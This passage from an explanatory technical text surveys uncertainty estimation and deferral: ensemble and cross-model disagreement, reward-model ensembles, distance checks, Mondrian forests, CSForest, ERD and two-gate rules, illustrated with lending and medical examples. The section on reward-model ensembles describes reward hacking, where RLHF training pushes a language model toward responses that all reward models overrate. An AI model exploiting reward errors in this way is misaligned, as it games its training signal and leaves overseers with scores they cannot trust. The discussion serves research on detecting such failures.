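- *NoisyCoconut* (2026) compared several reasoning paths from one model. Across five models and three benchmarks, error rates were typically 40% to 70% when few paths agreed and generally below 15% when all did.
- *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) added disagreement between models to the variation among one model's samples. The combined score gave lower error than the samples alone at almost every level of coverage.
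- *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used how improbable a second model finds the first model's answer. Over 15 pairs of models, this was also a useful signal for abstaining.

Vote counts leave out much of the information in the members' answers. In *DiscoUQ* (2026), a system that relied on vote counts could answer 40.4% of the questions in a broad knowledge test while staying at least 95% accurate. A method that also used the structure of the disagreement could answer 65.6%.

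Fine-tuned copies have also done well. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) trained several adapters independently and used them to answer questions about a passage of text. When the system answered 80% of the questions, it was 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the best single-model method. Replacing the passage with a different one reduced the share of questions it answered from 47.6% to 3.6%.

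Designers want the copies to disagree on an unfamiliar input, and a wrong passage can cause this because each copy has to guess. But a wrong passage is a gross fault, like a table row from an unrelated dataset about songs. A subtler fault, such as one outdated fact in the passage, would give every copy the same wrong answer, so they could agree on it.

### Checking answers when every sample agrees

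When all the votes are the same, the system needs other information to decide whether to answer. Wang and colleagues prompted their model to write search queries for evidence against its unanimous answer. They then added the retrieved medical texts to the context for all eight samples and had the model generate each answer again.

On three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it was originally wrong and in 3.3% to 5.5% of those where it was originally right. The changes depended on the texts, since none of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA changed when Wang and colleagues told the model to challenge its answer but gave it no texts.

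Most wrong answers survived this challenge, so Wang and colleagues combined it with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. On MedQA, the system used the combined score to answer 55% of the questions on which the samples had agreed unanimously and defer the rest. Its error rate was 9.0% on the questions it answered, compared with 13.4% across all the unanimous ones. The challenge took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for producing the original answers.

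The threshold came with a statistical guarantee, but as in conformal prediction, the guarantee would no longer hold if the distribution of questions shifted. When Wang and colleagues pooled questions from two medical benchmarks, they found no threshold that met any of their error targets. A hospital would have to calibrate the method on its own questions and recalibrate it whenever the mix changed.

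### Disagreement between reward models

Developers also use ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people would probably like them. The language model then learns to write responses that score well. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) explains that this training can push the language model towards responses unlike any the reward models learned from, for which a high score no longer means a good response. Developers commonly lower the score when the reward models disagree, which has a similar purpose to deferral.

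According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the members of these ensembles usually differ in their random seeds and sometimes in resampled training data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the members share one language model and differ only in a small final layer that produces the score. They still disagreed about the same responses, but a fault in the shared model would affect all of them.

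Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose three reward models all give a response 8 out of 10. The response may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and have a feature that all three overrate, such as a confident tone. The scores, and therefore the disagreement, are the same in both cases.

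Shared errors are more likely to matter when a system generates many candidate responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, because this favours responses that all the reward models overrate. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help with these responses, because the reward models agree about them. Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the expected overestimate grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 16 candidates to 256 raises it by 41%.

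Afrin and Shihab review earlier experiments that fit this account. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that the uncertainty estimates of an ensemble of reward models were only weakly related to its error. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward errors but did not prevent it where all the members had the same fault. Members that differed before fine-tuning worked better than members that differed only in fine-tuning.

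Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence of quality, such as a test that runs the code a model has written. Another language model can serve as a check, but Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in its scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the reward models. They recommend two checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate model, so that a designer can distinguish noise that affects only one check from a fault in the ensemble.

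## Adding a distance check or training the members to disagree

The trees in a forest trained on values from 0 to 10 disagree no more at x = 1,000 than at x = 10, and growing more trees doesn't help. Designers can fix this by measuring how far an input lies from the training data, or by training the trees to agree on the labelled cases and disagree elsewhere.

### Range checks and similarity to past cases

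The simplest distance check stores the lowest and highest training value of each feature and flags any input outside those limits. It catches x = 1,000, the applicant who earns ten times as much as anyone in the lender's table, and the first applicant from abroad. It misses an applicant who combines a high income with heavy debts, because each value is within its limits.

Flagging any case with a value outside the training range raises more false alarms as the number of features grows. With 1,000 training cases, a new familiar case has a 0.2% chance of falling outside the range on any one feature. With 100 unrelated features, the chance of falling outside on at least one is 18%. A better score adds up how far the values fall outside their ranges, with a threshold set on held-out familiar cases.

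A nearest-neighbour check puts the features on a common scale and measures the distance from the input to the closest training case, or the average distance to the closest few. This also catches new combinations and gaps inside the training range. In Liu and Wallqvist's work on molecules, for example, similarity to the training data beat ensemble variance outside the training range. However, the designer has to choose the scale, and an irrelevant feature can count as much as income. The same distance can also be more unusual where training cases are dense than where they are sparse. The local outlier factor, a standard anomaly score, allows for this by comparing the density of training cases around the input with the density around its neighbours.

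Pixel distances between photographs mean little, so image systems usually measure distance between a network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its answer. Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, warn that a network can give an unfamiliar image nearly the same features as a familiar one, and no later check can separate them. They tested a score trained to stay near zero on familiar photographs. Its AUROC for detecting pictures of house numbers was 22% with a weak network, far worse than guessing, and 79% with a stronger one.

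### Why shared leaves don't measure distance

A forest has its own measure of similarity, which needs no choice of scale. The proximity of two cases is the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf, so features that no tree uses don't affect it.

*Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* uses a refined version. In each tree, every training case in the input's leaf gets a weight equal to its number of copies in the leaf divided by the total number of copies there. A case's average weight over the trees is its contribution to the forest's prediction. The trust score of a new input is the sum of these average weights over the training cases that the forest classified correctly out of bag. If three cases have average weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the forest classified only the first two correctly, the score is 0.8.

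This score helps find familiar regions where the forest often makes mistakes. But the weights add up to 1 for every new input, so they can't reveal whether an input is far from all the training cases. In the example with eleven training cases, x = 1,000 reaches the same leaf as x = 10 in every tree, so the two inputs have the same proximities and the same trust score.

*Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, by Devos, Perini and colleagues, looks for unusual combinations of leaves instead. The method lists the leaf that the input reaches in each tree and compares this list with the lists for correctly classified training cases of the predicted class. The score is the number of trees in which the input and the closest of these cases reach different leaves.

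Most combinations of leaves never occur in training. On a dataset of 20,600 California homes, eight trees of depth 5 allowed 385,214 combinations. Suppose half of 100 trees split only on income and half only on debt. An applicant with a high income and heavy debts lands in the same leaves as past repayers in 50 trees and in different leaves in the other 50, so the score is 50. If all 100 trees split only on income, the score is 0. The score is also 0 for x = 1,000, provided the forest correctly classifies the training case at x = 10.

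Devos and colleagues tested the score on inputs that an attacker had changed slightly to cause an error. It outperformed the other detectors they tried, but detecting inputs changed on purpose is a different problem from detecting a new kind of tumour or applicant.

Isolation forests, which are often used to find anomalies, also produce scores that stop changing beyond the edge of the training data. Each tree splits at random points until it has separated the cases, and unusual cases tend to separate after fewer splits. All the splits lie within the observed range, so x = 1,000 gets the same score as the largest training value. That score may still be high enough to trigger a warning.

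When many unfamiliar inputs arrive together, the trees' failure to separate them can itself serve as a signal. *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scores each test case by the average share of trees that separate it from the other test cases. Familiar cases usually land in different leaves, while inputs beyond the edge of the training data land in the same few leaves and get low scores. The method distinguished tables on bank marketing, diabetes and electricity with AUROCs of 99.9% or 100%, but these tables are so different that they are easy to tell apart. The AUROC was 83% when the method had to distinguish between two similar collections of small object photographs.

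Trees can separate two test cases even when all the test data lie outside the region of the training data, although Shen and colleagues present a theorem that they never do. For example, a group of applicants with enormous incomes lies outside that region, but splits on debt still separate them from one another. The method also needs a batch of test cases. If only 2% of the batch is unfamiliar, the method compares each unfamiliar case mostly with familiar ones, which weakens the signal.

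### How a Mondrian tree responds to distance

Mondrian trees build distance into the forest itself. Balog (2015), in *The Mondrian Process in Machine Learning*, describes the random process behind them, which cuts a box into smaller boxes. To grow a tree, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw the smallest box that contains all the training cases in the current group.
2. Draw a random waiting time until the next split. Its average is 1 divided by the sum of the box's side lengths, so large boxes tend to split sooner.
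3. Choose a feature with probability proportional to the length of its side, and a threshold at random along that side.
4. Divide the cases at the threshold and start again with each group, using a new box that fits only that group.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stop splitting a group when it has fewer than ten cases. Unlike the leaves of an ordinary tree, the boxes don't cover the whole space, so a new input can fall outside them.

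At each box on its path, such an input has some chance of branching off into a new leaf of its own. Let d be the distance by which it lies outside the box, added up over the features, and w the waiting time before that box splits. If the box had been large enough to include the input, the extra space would have had its own chance of a split, and any split there would have separated the input from the training cases. By the properties of the waiting times that Balog sets out:

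chance of branching off = 1 − exp(−w × d)

Averaged over many trees, the chance of branching off at the first box is d / (L + d), where L is the sum of that box's side lengths. Suppose the lender scales income and debt to run from 0 to 1 in the training data, so L is 2. An applicant who earns ten times the highest past income has an income of 10 on this scale, so d is 9 and the applicant branches off at the top of about 82% of the trees. For an applicant who earns 10% more than the highest past income, the share is about 5%.

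An applicant with a high income and heavy debts lies inside the first box. But after a split on income separates the high earners, their box contains only small debts, so the applicant lies outside it and can branch off there.

The tree combines the distributions for all possible branching points, weighting each by its probability. An input that branches off near the top gets a prediction close to the average of the whole training set, with a wide spread of possible outcomes, which is how the prediction returns to the prior.

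A designer who uses these forests should therefore base the score on the total variance, which includes the variance within each tree. Far from the data, nearly all the trees return the same overall average, so the spread of their means can be small. But the total variance levels off at a limit set by the prior, so at x = 1,000 it can indicate that the input is unfamiliar but not that the error is about 990.

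The method's main weakness is irrelevant features, because it chooses splits without using the outcomes. If the lender adds 98 meaningless columns with values between 0 and 1, only 2% of the first splits use income or debt. The ten-times earner then branches off at the top in 8% of trees instead of 82%, but can still branch off lower down. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest selecting features beforehand, but that could also remove the "country" column, which never varied in training but would reveal an applicant from abroad.

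Choosing splits this way also makes the forest somewhat less accurate. With 700,000 training flights, the typical error in predicting flight delays was 26.6 for the Mondrian forest and 24.1 for the standard one.

### Letting unlabelled cases reveal a new class

A hospital that analyses samples in batches can also learn from the new samples before anyone has labelled them. Han, Xu and Guan (2024), in *Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection*, present a method called CSForest, which works as follows:

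1. Treat the unlabelled batch as an extra class called "test", and grow trees that separate it from the known classes.
2. For each new case and each known class, average the trees' predictions for that class. Leave out any tree that trained on the new case or on the training case it is being compared with.
3. Keep the class as a possible answer if the new case's score is at least as high as those of enough training cases from that class.
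4. Return all the classes that remain. If none remain, return an empty set, which marks the case as an outlier.

A region where a known class is common contains both labelled and "test" cases, so new and old members of that class get similar scores. When a new class appears, its region contains only "test" cases, and every known class scores close to zero there.

The cut-off in step 3 works like a conformal threshold. Suppose a class has 99 training cases and the new case scores at least as high as only two of them. Its rank is (1 + 2)/100, or 3%, so a 5% cut-off rules out that class.

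Han and colleagues trained CSForest on handwritten digits from 0 to 5 and tested it on all ten digits. It returned an empty set for about 90% of the unseen digits. Across the whole test set, 9% of its answers included a wrong digit, compared with 34% for a conformal forest that did not use the unlabelled cases. With only five test cases per digit, it detected about 40% of the unseen ones, so it would be of little help to a hospital that sees one unusual tumour a month.

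With a 5% cut-off, the method provably keeps the correct label for at least 90% of the cases in each known class, and it kept about 95% in the tests. This guarantee still holds if the classes become more or less common, but it assumes that the features within each class don't change. A new laboratory machine that alters every measurement would break this assumption, and the method might return empty sets for ordinary tumours. The method must also rebuild its forest (3,000 trees in these tests) for each batch, so it doesn't suit a lender that must answer each applicant immediately.

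### Training a forest to recognise unfamiliar scans

A designer who already has examples of OOD inputs can train a forest to recognise them directly. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) does this for a network that outlines lung tumours in CT scans. Its method, RF-Deep, collects the network's internal features from several regions around the predicted tumour and trains a random forest on them to separate in-distribution scans from OOD ones. The forest's output is the detection score, so the method does not use tree disagreement.

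RF-Deep needs as few as 40 labelled scans, 20 familiar and 20 OOD. In tests on 2,232 scans, its AUROC was above 93% for chest scans from patients with blood clots in the lungs or negative COVID-19 tests, 4 to 7 percentage points higher than the next best method. For scans of kidney cancer or a healthy pancreas, it was above 99%.

An earlier version, described in *Random forest-based out-of-distribution detection for robust lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025), still made mistakes. At a threshold with a true-positive rate of 95%, its false-positive rate was 18% for scans with blood clots, 28% for COVID-19 scans and below 1% for abdominal scans.

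Forty scans are easy to collect, but someone has to decide which unfamiliar scans to include. The forest learns splits that separate those examples from the familiar scans. A scan that resembles neither group, perhaps because of a new kind of implant, can fall on either side of those splits.

### Ensembles with regularized disagreement

The second repair changes the members instead of adding a separate check. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang describe one such method, ensembles with regularized disagreement (ERD), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2022). It uses neural networks and, like CSForest, an unlabelled batch that contains both familiar and unfamiliar cases:

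1. Train one network on the labelled data.
2. Make a copy for each member of the ensemble and choose a different class for each copy.
3. Give every unlabelled case the copy's chosen class as its label, and continue training the copy on these cases together with the correctly labelled ones.
4. Stop when the copy starts to lose accuracy on held-out familiar cases.

Suppose a clinic's unlabelled X-rays include pneumonia, which the network was trained to recognise, and a new disease. One copy of the network learns to label them all "healthy" and another to label them all "pneumonia". The first copy takes longer to learn the "healthy" label for the pneumonia cases because many correctly labelled X-rays contradict it. No labelled X-rays contradict either label for the new disease. If training stops in time, both copies still recognise pneumonia but disagree about the new disease. Țifrea and colleagues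 prove that such a stopping point exists for a simple network and data that form well-separated clusters.

Their disagreement score is half the sum of the absolute differences between two members' class probabilities, averaged over every pair of members. If one member gives "healthy" 90% and another gives it 20%, with the rest on "pneumonia", that pair's score is 0.7.

The table compares the AUROC of this score with that of the entropy of the averaged prediction. In the second and third rows, half the classes in a collection were missing from the labelled data and served as the OOD cases.

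| Familiar and OOD images | Ordinary ensemble, entropy | Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | ERD, entropy | ERD, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 84% | 79% | 36% | 100% |
| Two halves of CIFAR-10 | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Two halves of CIFAR-100 | 78% | 76% | 63% | 81% |
| Average of six tests | 87% | 86% | 77% | 94% |

Replacing entropy with disagreement slightly hurt ordinary ensembles, whose members are often too similar for disagreement to add much, but it greatly helped ERD. If five ERD members are each certain of a different class, their averaged prediction has an entropy of only 2.3 bits. An ambiguous familiar photograph can reach 6.6 bits if the members spread their probability evenly over all 100 classes. This difference probably explains why entropy did so badly in the first row.

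The extra training takes about five minutes on two graphics processors, and even two members work well. The need for unlabelled data is a bigger drawback. In the main tests, half the unlabelled images were OOD. The method also worked with other proportions, but Țifrea and colleagues say it doesn't suit very rare outliers or real-time decisions.

They also tested ERD on OOD images that differed from those in the unlabelled batch. They trained it with clean images of the missing CIFAR-10 classes, then added blur, noise and similar damage to the OOD test images. The average AUROC was 93% with mild damage and 91% with severe damage. This is encouraging, but the test images still showed the same missing classes. The training does not make the members disagree about a class that looks nothing like the unlabelled images.

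ERD can also fail when the unlabelled batch contains the cases it is meant to detect. Its AUROC for unseen diseases was 46% on one collection of chest X-rays, slightly worse than guessing, and 77% on another. A hospital trying to spot a new lung disease would face the difficult case, where the new disease looks very similar to a known one. The correctly labelled X-rays then also slow down the learning of false labels on the new disease, and training may stop before the members disagree about it.

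### Other ways to make the members differ

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) trains the members one after another with a method called D-BAT. Each new member is trained to fit the labelled data and to disagree with the earlier members on unlabelled cases. With two classes, if two members give "repaid" probabilities p and q, the chance that answers drawn from them differ is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The training penalty is the negative logarithm of this chance. If both members give 90%, the chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.7. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.2.

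D-BAT works best if most of the unlabelled cases are unfamiliar. On familiar cases, the penalty for agreement pushes the new member away from answers that are probably correct, and only the labelled data counteract this.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, which gives one shared network several output layers. Training fits each layer to the labelled data while making the layers' predictions on unlabelled data as statistically independent as possible. It also keeps each layer's mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix, so that no layer can become independent by always predicting the same class.

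Suppose rulers appear in all the labelled photographs of malignant moles and in none of the harmless ones. One output layer can learn to rely on the ruler and another on the mole, but only if the unlabelled photographs include some malignant moles without rulers or harmless ones with them. Otherwise, the two rules always give the same answers, and training cannot separate them. Lee and colleagues then use a few new labels to choose the best output layer, so their aim is to find a better model, not to decide when to defer.

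Randomized prior functions, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed in 2018, need no unlabelled data. Each member is the sum of two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained so that the sum fits the training data. The fixed network is different for each member, so the members' predictions can differ where there is no training data.

The same idea can work with trees. For the training data with y = x, each tree gets a random line a × x, where the slopes a have a standard deviation of 0.1. The tree is trained on y minus its line, and the line is then added back to its predictions. A fully grown tree trained on all eleven cases predicts 10 at x = 10, whatever the value of a. For larger x, it predicts 10 + a(x − 10), so the standard deviation across trees is 0.2 at x = 12 and 99 at x = 1,000.

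The random lines make the trees disagree more as an input gets farther from the cases in a leaf. The designer has to choose the size of the slopes, and random slopes on meaningless columns would cause needless deferrals. If y = x continues to hold, the spread of 99 is still much smaller than the error.

Gillis and Spadon make members differ without using unlabelled data or random functions. They train 32 small output sections on one fixed network and penalize correlation between the sections' internal signals. The AUROC for house numbers was 91.2% on one network and 94.6% on another, up from 89.2% and 92.2% with a method that only made the members' weights different, and accuracy did not fall. For unseen classes of similar photographs, the AUROC rose from 84.3% to 85.8% on the first network and hardly changed on the second. The penalty applies only to training images, so it encourages members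 to differ in general, not to disagree about any particular kind of unfamiliar input.

The choice between these methods depends largely on which extra data the designer can get:

| Method | Extra data | If the unfamiliar input differs from those data |
|---|---|---|
| RF-Deep | Labelled OOD examples | It may fall on the familiar side of the forest's splits |
| CSForest | The unlabelled batch to be classified | The forest must be rebuilt for each new batch |
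| ERD | Unlabelled familiar and OOD cases | The members may agree |
| D-BAT | Unlabelled cases, preferably mostly OOD | The members may agree |
| DivDis | Unlabelled cases in which competing rules give different answers | The output layers may all follow the same misleading rule |
| Prior functions or a correlation penalty | None | Disagreement depends on the random functions or on the shared network |

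### Using two gates

A system can defer an input if either the trees' disagreement on it or its distance from the training data is above a threshold. This rule can work with an existing forest, since a nearest-neighbour check needs only the training data. Pires and colleagues similarly combined a density score with total uncertainty.

With the second gate, the system also defers a larger share of familiar cases. If each gate defers 5% of them, the two together defer between 5% and 10%, depending on how much they overlap. Setting each threshold to defer 2.5% keeps the total at or below 5%.

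Suppose the lender scales income and debt from 0 to 1 again. Past applicants with incomes above 0.5 all had debts below 0.5 and repaid. Those with incomes below 0.5 all had debts above 0.5 and defaulted. Each split can use only one randomly drawn feature, so about half the trees split on income and half on debt, both near 0.5. The thresholds are 0.3 bits for mutual information and 0.1 for the distance to the nearest past applicant. Four new people apply:

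| Applicant | Income | Debt | Mutual information | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns ten times the past maximum | 10 | 0.2 | 0 bits | 9.0 | Deferred for distance |
| Has a high income and heavy debts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.4 | Deferred for both |
| Uses a stolen identity and invented figures | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 bit | 0.06 | Deferred for disagreement |
| Has ordinary figures but applies in a recession | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 bits | 0.01 | Answered "repaid" |

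All the trees predict that the first applicant will repay, so only the distance gate stops the case. The second applicant is far from all past applicants, and the trees that split on income predict a different outcome from those that split on debt. The third is close enough to past applicants to pass the distance gate, but the trees disagree about whether this applicant will repay.

The rule catches the third applicant because of the invented figures; it does not detect fraud itself. The application would have passed both gates if the fraudster had copied a good customer's income and debt, or if every tree had split on income.

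The fourth applicant passes both gates because the recession changes neither the applicant's figures nor the trees. Only new information, such as a rise in missed first payments, can reveal the recession's effect.
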